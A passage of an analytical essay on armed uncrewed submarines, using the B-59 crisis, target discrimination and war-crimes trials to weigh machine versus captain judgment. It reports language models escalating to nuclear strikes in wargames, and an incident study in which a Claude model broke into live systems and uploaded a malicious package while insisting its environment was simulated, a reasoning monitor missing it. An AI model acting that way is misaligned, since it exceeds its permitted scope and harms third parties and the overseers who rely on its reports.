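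Devitt acknowledges that the medical model has a poor record. Patients have used care directives since the 1970s, but researchers have found little link between them and the outcomes that matter. Illness takes unexpected turns, and few patients discuss their wishes in enough depth to cover them all. Devitt replies that a commander can restrict a machine to functions that people can plan for, and that the machine will not depart from what was agreed. That makes the vehicle more predictable, but not the enemy or any neutral ships nearby.

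A care directive, like a letter of last resort, has human readers. If its wording does not fit the patient's condition, doctors and relatives can discuss what the patient would have wanted. An advance control directive instead relies on software to recognise that its author did not foresee the situation.

Devitt expects orders for machines to be much more detailed than orders for people, with many more options and authorised responses. But Devitt also notes that a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster at the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War. People could still abandon the plan when it went wrong. A vehicle could do so only if somebody had authorised an alternative or if its fallback was to stop. Stopping is usually safe, except for the forces that depend on the vehicle.

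### Telling targets apart at sea

Software might not need a captain's general judgement if its decisions were simple enough. *When Robots Rule the Waves?* (Sparrow and Lucas, 2016) argues that telling legitimate targets from illegitimate ones is probably easier at sea than on land, because there are fewer potential targets and civilians are more spread out. Radar and sonar are also better at distinguishing military ships from civilian ones than sensors on land are at distinguishing fighters from civilians.

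Submarines look like the easiest targets for robots to identify. Few civilian submarines are as large as military ones or sound like them, and those that exist mostly work around oil rigs and undersea cables. Sparrow and Lucas expect that if robots can learn to distinguish targets anywhere, it will be on and under the sea. The two often disagree about autonomous weapons, which makes their agreement here more persuasive.

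They nevertheless describe four hard cases.

**Neutral warships.** Software has to identify a ship's nationality as well as its type. This may require judging how the ship has behaved over time and what it seems to be preparing to do. This also weakens the case that submarines are easy targets, because several navies may own the same class. Russia, China, India, Iran, Algeria and Vietnam have all operated Kilo-class submarines, so a UUV that identified a Kilo would still need to know whose it was. It could avoid the problem by attacking only vessels that were already firing, but Sparrow and Lucas point out that this would make it much less useful.

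An enemy ship that has clearly surrendered is no longer a lawful target. Crews signal surrender with flags, lights and changes in how they handle the ship, none of which a submerged vehicle can easily detect by sound. Ships might one day carry a "surrender beacon" that autonomous weapons could recognise.

**Disabled ships.** A ship may be too badly damaged to fight or to signal surrender. People can sometimes recognise this from their general knowledge of ships and what crews are likely to do. Sparrow and Lucas say software should be able to recognise it at least as well as people can before a navy uses it.

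A merchant ship may become a lawful target by carrying enemy troops or otherwise contributing to military action. Software can't easily tell from outside whether a ship is doing this, and an uncrewed vehicle probably can't stop and search the ship.

Captains have made mistakes in cases like these too. A captain may also avoid using active sonar, which sends out sound and listens for echoes, or surfacing for a better look, because either could get the crew killed. A UUV has no crew, so its owner could require it to take those risks. Sparrow and Lucas add that losing the vehicle might still endanger friendly forces that were relying on it.

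How much a UUV must recognise depends partly on whether it counts as a vessel or a weapon. Sparrow and Lucas write that if a ship surrenders after a captain has fired a torpedo at it, its destruction is a tragedy but not a crime. If the captain can see that the ship has surrendered and fires anyway, he commits a war crime. A navy might prefer to call its UUV a kind of torpedo so that it would not need to recognise surrender. Sparrow and Lucas find this classification less convincing when days pass between launch and attack. Calling the UUV a torpedo would also undermine the argument from precedent, which compares the software to a captain. A navy that makes this comparison should expect the software to meet a captain's obligations.

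### What would make the two comparable?

The software counterparts resemble the ways navies build trust in captains, but each differs in a way that matters.

| For captains | Nearest software counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Years at sea | Simulations and recorded trials | A simulation contains only what its designers thought to include |
| Perisher | Qualification tests | Software can take far more tests, but may fail in ways examiners don't expect |
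| Reliability screening | Code inspection and attempts to provoke violations | Engineers can inspect code, but may not understand behaviour it learned from data |
| Shared doctrine | Checkable orders and advance directives | Software may follow the wording and miss the purpose |
| Removal from command | Withdrawal or an update | A fault may affect every vehicle, and an update may not reach those at sea |

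The strongest objection to calling software competent is that good performance in known trials is weak evidence of how it will handle cases nobody foresaw. But Teacher can't foresee every case either, and examines students on only a few weeks of them. A defender of the software could ask why a sample of cases is enough to judge a captain but not a machine. McGeehan makes the related point that people sometimes behave unexpectedly too.

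Statistics alone would not justify much confidence in a captain or software. If someone makes no errors in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident only that their true error rate is below about 3/*n*. A student captain who handled 30 attacks perfectly might still get almost one in ten wrong. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without an error, which is impractical for a student but easy for software in a simulator.

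Teacher can rely on a smaller sample because people already know a lot about how other people behave. A student who stays calm, checks one sensor against another and admits mistakes will probably do the same in a new situation. Teacher has watched many officers and was once a student too. Examiners have much less basis for predicting how software will behave, since it may classify thousands of contacts correctly and then fail on one that a person would find easy. More trials make up for this only if they resemble what the vehicle will meet in war.

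Having more vehicles does not help either, because testing 50 UUVs that run the same software is little better than testing one of them 50 times. An enemy who found a weakness in that software could exploit it against the whole fleet. Captains are less consistent than software, but because they differ from one another, one captain's bad habit endangers only one submarine, and they are harder to fool all at once.

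A fairer comparison would put qualified captains and the software through the same encounters. An independent team would have to design them and keep them secret, so that engineers could not tune the software to pass. The encounters should include neutral submarines of the same class as the enemy's, disabled ships, decoys, broken sensors and outdated orders. The team would count missed attacks as well as wrongful ones, because software could avoid every wrongful attack by never firing. The test would also produce an error rate for captains, which history can't provide, though only for captains who knew they were in an exercise.

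The navy could then install the software aboard crewed submarines without giving it control of the weapons. Over several years of patrols, the software would record what it would have done about each contact, and analysts could compare these records with the captain's judgement and with anything they learned later. This would be the nearest equivalent to an officer's years at sea, but it would still provide little evidence about combat, because submarines have rarely attacked ships since 1945. Navies also lack this evidence about today's captains, most of whom have never fired a torpedo at an enemy.

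The navy would also have to decide what score is good enough. The sensible comparison is with officers who pass Perisher, since only they can command Royal Navy submarines. But Sparrow and Lucas report disagreement about whether matching human performance is enough. People who care mainly about protecting civilians may accept software that makes no more mistakes than captains do, and may even feel obliged to use it if it makes fewer. Others think the laws of war require a human to make the decision to kill, in which case no test result would be enough.

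Outsiders might never see the results, because a navy would have good reason to keep them secret. An enemy who learned which contacts the software failed to identify correctly would know what to imitate.

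## Would a machine have held its fire aboard B-59?

Whether a machine aboard B-59 would have fired depends mostly on choices its designers made before the submarine sailed. Suppose B-59 had carried a computer instead of a crew, and the computer could launch any torpedo, including the nuclear one, without a code from Moscow. On 27 October 1962 it would have been in the same situation as Captain Savitsky, with hours of explosions near the hull, no contact with Moscow and a nearly empty battery.

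### Fixed rules

The simplest machine follows a rule such as "fire if attacked". It cannot apply this rule until somebody defines "attacked" in terms of what its sensors can measure.

Engineers might choose a pressure sensor on the hull to detect an attack. The peak pressure of an underwater explosion depends on the cube root of the explosive's weight divided by the distance, so a charge 1,000 times lighter produces the same peak at a tenth of the distance. A practice charge the size of a hand grenade, ten metres away, would produce about the same peak as a full-sized depth charge at 100 metres. If the engineers had set the sensor to treat that pressure as an attack, the machine would have fired at the first close explosion, hours before Savitsky lost his temper.

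They might instead define an attack as a hole in the hull, as in the oral instructions that Ryurik Ketov, the captain of B-4, remembered. B-59 apparently had no hole, so a machine with this rule would have held its fire. A machine following the written rule would not have fired the nuclear torpedo either, because no order came from Moscow. But if it relied on the pressure sensor, it could still have mistaken the charges for an armed attack and sunk a destroyer with a conventional torpedo.

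Lost contact would make no difference to a machine unless one of its rules mentioned it. A designer worried about a surprise attack might have added such a rule, for example that explosions plus 12 hours of silence mean war. B-59 could have met both conditions because it was hiding from ships that were dropping practice charges.

The machine's rule for a low battery would matter in a similar way. A rule to surface at a set charge would bring it up among the destroyers, where it would again have to determine whether it had been "attacked", this time by gunfire from aircraft. A rule to use the weapons before losing the power to launch them would be much more dangerous.

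Fixed rules do have one advantage over the Soviet captains' instructions. A computer would not have acted on Vice-Admiral Rassokha's reported advice to use the nuclear weapons first unless somebody had programmed it to.

### Classifying the threat

A more capable machine would use sonar, pressure and other data to estimate the probability that it was under attack. It could measure each pressure wave's duration as well as its peak. In the example above, the wave from the depth charge lasts ten times as long, so software trained on recordings of both kinds of explosion could probably tell them apart.

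However, the Soviet navy would have had few relevant recordings because the Americans invented their signalling procedure that week. If the software could only output "attack" or "no attack", it would have had to classify an unfamiliar event as one or the other. With a third output, "unknown", it could have kept listening.

The software could also overestimate the odds of an attack by treating each explosion as independent evidence. Suppose each one is twice as likely to occur in an attack as otherwise. After 20 explosions, the software would multiply the odds of an attack by 2²⁰, or about a million. But the explosions come from the same few ships, and if the first was a signal, the rest probably are too.

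The submarine's survival was also evidence that it was not under real attack. If a real attack had an even chance of damaging the submarine in any given hour, the submarine would get through four hours unharmed only one time in 16. Software that took this into account would have lowered its estimate of the probability of an attack as the afternoon went on.

The designers must also decide how probable an attack must be before the machine fires. Let *p* be the probability of a real attack, and suppose that firing by mistake is *k* times as bad as failing to answer a real attack. Firing then does less expected harm than holding fire only if *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). For a conventional torpedo, a designer might set *k* at 10, which gives a threshold of 91%. For a nuclear torpedo, *k* should be far higher, and even a value of 1,000 gives a threshold of 99.9%.

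Lost contact should barely change *p*, because submerged submarines are often out of contact in peacetime. A low battery should not change it at all, since it is not evidence of what the Americans are doing. A low battery could still lead the machine to fire if its designers gave heavy weight to the risk of losing the submarine by waiting.

### A general AI model in a crisis

A general AI model, such as a large language model, could have considered the orders, the sensor log and any intercepted American broadcasts together. If the American notice about signalling charges had arrived, the model might have connected it with the explosions, even though charges from several ships had muddled the count. It might also have reasoned that a navy trying to sink the submarine would have used bigger charges. But its decision would have depended heavily on how somebody had described its task.

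The evidence comes from experiments with language models, which are not known to run UUVs. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

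In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear strikes. This is a share of games, although the headline of Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) makes it sound like a share of decisions. The share of games in which a side actually used nuclear weapons may be lower, because Payne counted every action at or above that level, and some of the more extreme actions were only threats.

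Savitsky faced a deadline because of B-59's battery, and GPT-5.2 played very differently when it had one. It reached the tactical level in all eight of its appearances in games with a time limit, but in only one of six in games without a limit (a game against itself counts as two appearances). These numbers are small, and the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect of time pressure.

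Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and none of the models ever used them. Savitsky ended the chase by surfacing in front of the ships hunting him, as they wanted, which was close to a concession.

Payne also included accidents, in which the game replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one and told only that player. The opponent could not tell an accident from a deliberate escalation. A model aboard B-59 would have had a similar problem with the practice charges, because the sound of the explosions would not have shown what the Americans meant by them.

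Two later experiments got very different results from each other. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a single decision at the end of a game whose earlier rounds were fixed. Each model advised a country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, and was told that the country's leaders expected to win. Five of the nine launched in most runs of every version, and four of those in nearly all runs, even when their country was already winning comfortably.

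In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) instead asked eight models to choose from a list of policies. They used 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, and threats and use together made up 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model.

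GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments:

| Experiment | Situation | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Long crisis, no deadline | Reached the tactical nuclear level in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne | Crisis with a deadline | Reached it in 8 of 8 appearances |
| Touchent | One decision, told to win, no possible retaliation | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the version |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation from a list | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

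The model's behaviour evidently depended more on the situation and the instructions than on a fixed attitude to nuclear weapons. Even a minor setting could matter. Touchent gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an English prompt in a game the model was already winning. It launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English, but in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) also found that describing a dispute in terms of coercion raised the rate of escalation across eight models from 10.7% to 28.6%.

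These results do not show that people would have done better, because neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues used human players. *Human vs. Machine*, an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, included 107 national security experts, who played a fictional crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options. The older language models in that experiment could be more aggressive than the experts. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), however, both people and models chose harsher actions as a crisis went on, and the people were roughly in the middle of the range.

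A closer test of B-59's situation would also withhold information. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame that gave human players and an AI-run opponent incomplete information about a Russian drilling platform that might have been civilian or military.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between language models provide data about language models, not about how people behave in a crisis. This is a good reason not to use the games to predict what governments will do, but it matters less for judging what a model would have done aboard B-59. They also suggest that models escalate because of the text they are trained on. Published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. If they are right,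 companies could make models more restrained by training them on different material.

A language model aboard B-59 might therefore have held its fire if instructed to use the least force consistent with its orders, but might have launched if instructed to win before the battery ran out. The wording would have mattered much less if the torpedo had a lock the model could not open.

### Fear, pride and a crew to save

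One argument that a machine would have held its fire is that heat and bad air had exhausted B-59's crew. Heat can break a computer, but it can't make it angry. In Orlov's account, Savitsky also worried about disgracing the navy, which would not concern a computer following fixed rules.

Most importantly, an uncrewed submarine has nobody aboard to save. A captain can be justified in firing in self-defence because the whole crew may otherwise die. The owner of an uncrewed submarine can program it to hold fire even if it will be destroyed. Few navies would order a crew to do the same, and none could be sure that the crew would obey. The owner might worry about an enemy capturing the nuclear torpedo, but could program the vehicle to sink itself first.

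This argument is strong for a machine with fixed rules or a classifier, but weaker for a language model, which is trained on human writing and can reproduce a proud leader's reasoning without feeling pride. In one of Payne's games, Claude identified that both sides were in a dangerous spiral, then escalated sharply on the grounds that backing down would show every rival that pressure worked.

Fear can also make people more careful, as it apparently did with Shumkov, the captain of B-130, who expected his nuclear torpedo to destroy his own submarine too. Payne notes that intense fear influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and suggests that models may lack it. Common Dreams quotes Zhao, a Princeton researcher, who suggested that the problem may go beyond missing emotions, because models may not understand "stakes" as people do. But Payne also considers the possibility that people have avoided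 nuclear war for 80 years partly by luck and are less restrained than they seem. Savitsky's behaviour fits either view, since fear may have made him call for the torpedo and then reconsider.

### When the situation no longer fits the orders

The case against the machine is that it may not notice when an order has stopped making sense. In B-59's instructions, an armed attack presumably meant an attempt to sink the submarine. Four hours of explosions that did no serious damage don't fit that meaning well, and an officer could see this without a rule about it. A machine with fixed rules could not, and although a language model might, recent incidents suggest that it could also explain the evidence away.

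In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library used by programmers worldwide. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

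Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action it had taken during the run, one action at a time. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs after only about 1% of its actions. It could interpret the evidence correctly, but earlier events in the run biased its interpretation.

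The researchers then replayed parts of the run with changes. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, stronger hints made it far more likely to write that the target might be real (88% of replays, up from about 11%), but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned the original route only when told outright that it was connected to the live internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

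Reminders also wore off quickly. A message restricting the model to the systems named in its task stopped it immediately in 90% of replays when sent just before its next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after receiving it. An armed vehicle that read its rules of engagement on leaving port could have a similar problem after weeks at sea, although nobody has shown that UUV software behaves this way.

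Savitsky apparently made the opposite mistake, taking harmless signals for war. Both mistakes are dangerous in an armed submarine. A model that has been through thousands of exercises might treat a real ship as part of another exercise, and one that has classified the situation as war might treat every later sound as an attack.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is less reassuring for a weapon, whose operators would be telling it to attack. In a simulated version of the test, newer models took a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. A research model in another of the incidents stopped as soon as it identified its target as real, but it carried on in most of the replays, so it may have stopped by chance.

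### Three officers or three copies?

Savitsky had colleagues who could disagree with him. If Ketov's account is right, Arkhipov was calmer than Savitsky and also better placed to see what was happening, because he was still on the conning tower when Savitsky turned to go below.

The value of a colleague depends on how independent he is. Suppose each of three officers would object to a mistaken launch with probability 0.6, and one objection is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the probability that none objects is 0.4³ = 0.064, so at least one objects 93.6% of the time. Three identical programs that always agree would stop the launch only 60% of the time, the same as one.

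For real officers, the chance that at least one objects falls between these figures. They share training and doctrine, hear the same explosions and breathe the same bad air, so they tend to make the same mistakes. But they also have different jobs, temperaments and views of the situation. If their judgments are identical in half of cases and independent in the other half, at least one objects 76.8% of the time, the average of 60% and 93.6%.

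An officer who doubts a launch must also be willing to say so. If doubtful officers stay silent 30% of the time, the chance that a given officer objects aloud falls from 60% to 42%. Three such officers would stop only 80.5% of mistaken launches, even if they acted fully independently. Arkhipov's equal rank probably made it easier for him to speak up.

Identical programs do not always agree in practice. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same model each crisis question five times, reordering the answer options each time, all five answers matched for only 43% of questions. For 24% of questions, the model chose a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. A navy could ask several times and fire only if every answer was to fire. This rule would have blocked most of the nuclear threats and strikes that the model DeepSeek recommended, since 78% of them came on questions where its five answers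 were split.

But random variation helps only when the model could give either answer. If every copy has the same flaw, asking again produces the same mistake. Gemini was the most consistent model on the crisis questions and also recommended nuclear use most often, so asking it repeatedly would have provided less protection.

Giving the second program different information may help more. Anthropic's fresh copies ran the same software as the model that went wrong, but they interpreted the evidence better because they saw it without the earlier history. By contrast, Anthropic found that a monitoring program that read Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the target was simulated. An uncrewed B-59 would therefore need a second program that assessed the sensor data independently, preferably with different software and sensors, and could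 block a launch.

Each added objector also makes a justified launch less likely. If each of three independent programs wrongly objected to 10% of justified launches, together they would block 27.1%. That would be a serious drawback for a crew defending their lives, but much less serious for an uncrewed submarine whose owner can accept losing it.

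## Who answers for a wrongful attack?

A captain who attacks on his own judgment may be the only person held responsible. A court-martial tried Commander Loughlin for sinking the *Awa Maru*, for example, though it convicted him only of negligence. After both world wars, courts tried submariners for the more serious offence of killing survivors of sinking ships. The judges had to decide how far a defendant could blame his orders, and whether the dangers of submarine warfare excused him. A UUV cannot be tried, so if one wrongly sank a ship, a court would have to look for a responsible person among those who built, programmed and deployed it.

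### The lifeboats of the *Llandovery Castle*

On the evening of 27 June 1918, the German submarine U-86 torpedoed a British hospital ship, the *Llandovery Castle*, about 116 miles south-west of the Fastnet Rock in Ireland. The ship was returning from Canada with 258 people aboard, all of them crew or medical staff. The shipping history website B&C Staff Register reprints an account of the case by Claud Mullins, who helped the British legal team at the later trial and quoted the judgment at length.

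U-86's captain, Helmut Patzig, knew that he was attacking a hospital ship and that his orders forbade it. The German naval command allowed captains to sink hospital ships only inside a particular zone, and U-86 was far from it. But Patzig suspected the British of using hospital ships to carry troops and munitions, and he seems to have expected to find American airmen aboard. Two of his officers, Ludwig Dithmar and Popitz, advised him not to fire.

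The ship sank in about ten minutes. Patzig then questioned its captain, a Canadian medical officer and two of the ship's officers, looking for evidence to justify the attack, but found none. He sent most of his crew below, keeping Dithmar, a second officer named John Boldt and an experienced gunner on deck. The men below heard the gun. At least three lifeboats had survived the sinking, but searchers found survivors in only one, and 234 people died. Patzig left the attack out of his log, drew a false course on the chart and made the crew promise to keep quiet.

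After the war, the Allies let Germany try a sample of accused men before its own supreme court in Leipzig. Patzig was on Britain's list, but nobody knew where he was, so the German authorities arrested Dithmar and Boldt on their own initiative. Both refused to explain what had happened, citing their promise to Patzig. The judges concluded that he had fired on the lifeboats to hide the sinking, and that the two officers had knowingly helped him.

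German law normally blamed only the officer who gave an order. The judges agreed that subordinates could usually assume an order was lawful, but not when everybody, including the accused, knew it was illegal. They thought such cases were rare, but any naval officer knew that he could not legally kill defenceless people in lifeboats, so Dithmar and Boldt should have refused.

The court sentenced each of them to four years in prison. The judges accepted in mitigation that disobeying a submarine commander would have been "something so unusual" that the men's failure to do so was understandable. But they also thought a refusal would have worked, because Patzig could not have hidden the sinking without his officers' help. Mullins believed Dithmar had quietly warned the Canadian medical officer to get away, which suggests he knew what was coming but could not bring himself to confront his captain.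 Both men soon escaped from jail with help from supporters, according to the Doughboy Foundation's *The Great War Atrocity That Changed War Crimes Prosecutions Forever*.

A few weeks earlier, the same court had acquitted the captain who torpedoed another hospital ship, the *Dover Castle*. The presiding judge, quoted in a newspaper report on Papers Past, said that the captain had followed his orders without exceeding them and had no reason to doubt that they were justified. Britain's attorney general told Parliament that English law did not recognise this German defence of superior orders (Hansard, 1921). In the German court's view, responsibility for the *Dover Castle* attack lay with the captain's superiors because they had made the decision. Patzig could not have used this defence, because he had decided to attack on his own and against his orders.

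### Five hours beside the wreckage of the *Peleus*

On 13 March 1944, U-852 sank the Greek steamship *Peleus* in the middle of the Atlantic. Most of the crew of 35 apparently reached rafts or floating wreckage. The submarine's captain, Heinz Eck, had one of them questioned and then ordered his men to fire machine guns and throw grenades at the rafts. The shooting lasted about five hours. A Portuguese ship picked up the three survivors more than 25 days later. Investigators could identify the submarine because aircraft later forced it ashore in East Africa with its log still aboard.

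A British military court tried Eck and four of his men in Hamburg in October 1945. *Law Reports Vol 1*, which the United Nations War Crimes Commission published in 1947, contains a detailed account. The prosecutors charged the men only with killing the survivors of the *Peleus*, not with sinking the ship.

Eck did not claim that anyone had ordered him to do this. His orders were to stay hidden, since Germany had recently lost every submarine of his type in that part of the Atlantic. He decided for himself that this meant destroying the wreckage, which could show an aircraft where a ship had gone down. He said he had seen nobody on the rafts when the firing began, but admitted realising that the survivors would die as a result. He treated the killing as part of how to carry out his orders, which navies leave to captains.

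Eck's lawyers called Captain Adalbert Schnee, the staff officer who had briefed him before he sailed. Schnee testified that a U-boat could travel only about 150 nautical miles in a night, too little to escape an air search, so Eck would have been in danger even if he had left at once. But when the court pressed Schnee on what he would have done in Eck's place, he said that Eck must have lost his nerve and that he himself "would not have done it."

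The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, left open whether a captain might ever be justified in killing an unarmed person to save his own life. He did not need to decide this, because Eck's actions did not fit Eck's explanation. A captain mainly trying to save his submarine would have left as fast as he could, and machine guns could not remove the oil patch that would show where the ship had sunk.

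The other defendants mostly blamed Eck's orders. The judge advocate conceded that sailors cannot carry a law library with them, and that it might be unfair to convict subordinates if it was hard to tell whether an order was legal. But he said the illegality of this order "must have been obvious to the most rudimentary intelligence".

The court convicted all five. A firing squad shot Eck, an officer named August Hoffmann and the ship's doctor, Walter Weisspfennig, on 30 November 1945. A junior sailor named Schwender received 15 years in prison. The engineer, Hans Lenz, received a life sentence. He had told Eck that he disagreed with the order and had at first gone below, but he later took a machine gun from Schwender, whom he considered unworthy to carry out such an order, and fired it himself. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *The Peleus Trial* asks students whether Lenz should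 have refused to take part, stopped the others or arrested his captain.

A year later, another British court convicted Karl-Heinz Moehle, who had briefed U-boat captains ashore. The case concerned an order from U-boat headquarters that forbade captains to rescue survivors. According to the trial report, *United Kingdom v Moehle* (1946), an order not to rescue people because rescue would endanger the submarine was legal, but an order to kill them was clearly illegal. Moehle had not fired at anyone. His conviction matters for UUVs because it shows that a person who prepares instructions on land can be guilty of a crime that others are to commit at sea.

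### What can a Trident captain know?

Dithmar, Boldt and the men under Eck could see whom they were shooting at, but the captain of a British ballistic missile submarine may not know where the missiles are going. Robert Forsyth and John Gower, who also argued over Forsyth's agreement not to fire without evidence of an attack, disagree about whether a captain who does not know the target is responsible for a launch.

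The Sunday Herald reports that in 1972 Forsyth formally discussed the law with his captain, and they agreed that firing in response to a nuclear attack was lawful. In openDemocracy's *It is the Trident submarine captain, not the UK PM*, he argues that the choice of whether to fire has since become much harder. Britain does not rule out using nuclear weapons first, for example to protect troops threatened with biological weapons, so a captain can no longer assume that a launch order means Britain is under attack.

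In the full article, republished by Radio Free (2019), Forsyth argues that a captain has a duty to judge whether a launch is lawful. He bases this duty on the Nuremberg principle that an order does not relieve a person of responsibility if a moral choice was possible, and on the International Criminal Court's rule that obeying a "manifestly unlawful" order can be a war crime. But he admits that a captain who is submerged and keeping radio silence will almost certainly not have the information to judge.

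Gower starts from the same lack of information but reaches the opposite conclusion. The Ferret's *Trident commanders ‘not legally responsible’ for nuclear attack* quotes him as saying that a captain on patrol cannot have the information needed to judge whether a launch is necessary or legal. The prime minister can, with advice from ministers and the attorney general, so Gower places the burden on the prime minister rather than on anyone in the firing chain. He also suspected disarmament campaigners of using the threat of prosecution to weaken captains' resolve.

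Forsyth replied that this left the captain in an impossible position. If the prime minister received bad legal advice, the captain could be a party to a war crime while believing that the government had taken the responsibility away.

The two trials support part of each argument. The courts convicted subordinates who knew the facts that made their orders criminal. The law professor Anthony Colangelo (2017) explains that a person who obeys an order is liable only if it is clearly illegal, not merely debatable. So a captain who receives a genuine launch order and knows nothing about the target would probably have a good defence. But Gower went further. CounterPunch's *UK Navy's Public Brawl over Responsibility for Nuclear Mass Destruction* (2021), an article hostile to him, quotes him as writing that captains have "no latitude" to delay or refuse an order "on any basis". This is hard to reconcile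 with either trial, because a captain who somehow knew that a launch was plainly criminal would have a duty to refuse.

The captain's ignorance is also partly the government's choice, because officials could include the reason for a launch in the firing message or brief captains on the legal limits before they sail. *International Tribunal for the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Hayes and Colangelo, 2019) drew on interviews about nuclear launch procedures and found that lower-ranking crew members had little or no guidance on legality. Their superiors simply told them to trust their leaders.

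Gower said that moving the burden away from the captain was unique to long-range nuclear weapons. His description also seems to suit a UUV, because the vehicle cannot take responsibility and somebody on land must, but there is a good reason not to extend it to torpedoes. A prime minister can learn most of the relevant facts about a military base before ordering a launch, because the base will still be there when the missile arrives. A commander who sends a UUV to hunt ships cannot know in advance which ships it will meet, or whether one of them will be neutral or trying to surrender.

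If the government has already selected one ship, as Britain's did with the *General Belgrano*, Gower's arrangement could work fairly well for a UUV. If the vehicle has to choose its own targets, Forsyth's demand for somebody who can judge the attack becomes more important. But nobody could meet that demand, because the people responsible would not have the facts available to the vehicle, and the vehicle could not be responsible for the attack.

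### The responsibility gap

Philosophers call this problem the responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias used the term in 2004 for harm done by machines that learn, when neither their makers nor their users could have predicted what they would do. Robert Sparrow, who wrote about robots at sea with Lucas in 2016, made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007).

Sparrow assumes that people can fight a war justly only if somebody can fairly take responsibility for the deaths they cause. Suppose a robot does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers may have warned the buyer about the robot's limits, and if it learns from experience, it may act in ways they neither intended nor foresaw. The commander sent the robot into battle but did not control its choice of target. The robot chose the target, but holding someone responsible involves being able to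 punish them, and it is hard to see what would count as punishing a machine. Sparrow compares the robot to a child soldier, who can act independently without being fully responsible. He concludes that using weapons that choose their own targets would be unethical.

His argument applies best to software whose behaviour nobody can predict. If a UUV attacked a ferry because an engineer had set a threshold too low, investigators might well find someone to blame. They would have more trouble if the vehicle had learned to recognise ships from millions of recordings and misidentified the ferry because it sounded unlike any of them.

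The main reply is that the commander who sends the weapon answers for it. Sparrow and Lucas describe a version of this view in which an armed UUV is a weapon and the people who deploy it are responsible for making sure that its use is lawful. On this view, the commander is at fault for deciding to send it, just as someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a crowd is to blame even though they did not choose whom it would bite.

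This works well against a reckless commander, but less well against a careful one. Suppose tests show that a UUV mistakes one neutral ship in 1,000 for an enemy, and that it will meet 200 neutral ships on a patrol. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake during the patrol is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. An officer who sends out a single vehicle could reasonably hope to avoid a mistake. A navy that sends out 20 vehicles on such patrols should expect about four. The senior officials who accepted that error rate for the whole fleet may deserve more of the blame than the officer who happened to launch the vehicle that sank a neutral ship.

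A court might still convict none of them. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, and knowing that some attack will probably go wrong is different from knowing that a particular attack will. The country that owned the UUV could owe compensation, but that would not hold any individual responsible for the deaths. The same kind of gap can exist with a human captain, since one who takes care but sinks the wrong ship by honest mistake has not committed a war crime either. But a court can question the captain about what he saw and believed, and decide whether the mistake was honest.

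Armed forces have accepted in principle that humans are responsible for what military AI does, but have not settled how this works in practice. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, quotes NATO's rule for military AI that "clear human responsibility shall apply". It describes a hypothetical officer who has 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by an ally's AI. The officer must answer for the recommendation despite having "neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit" the system, and published Australian doctrine does not yet explain what standard applies. A commander preparing a UUV would have far more time to study the software, but would not see the target before the attack.

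*Military autonomous underwater vehicles* (Tärnholm and Liwång, 2022) considers a case closer to this one. An armed vehicle spends three weeks without human contact, waiting to attack designated ships outside an enemy harbour, with fishing boats in the area and a neutral country nearby. The paper found that many of the difficulties were problems of trust and accountability, and that people might give up the benefits of such vehicles because of them. It also mentions a view that a machine can be accountable without being responsible. Investigators could then trace an attack to a software fault, but the families of the dead might reasonably feel that no one had answered for it.

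Governments disagree about how much control a person must have. According to The Cove, 42 countries called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, but Australia did not join them. A treaty requiring such control would still need rules on who stands trial when that control fails.

### Vessel or weapon?

Legal responsibility for a wrongful attack by a UUV depends on whether the UUV is a vessel or a weapon. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship has a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline, so prosecutors would question the commander first. A torpedo has no commander or crew, so they would look for the person who fired it.

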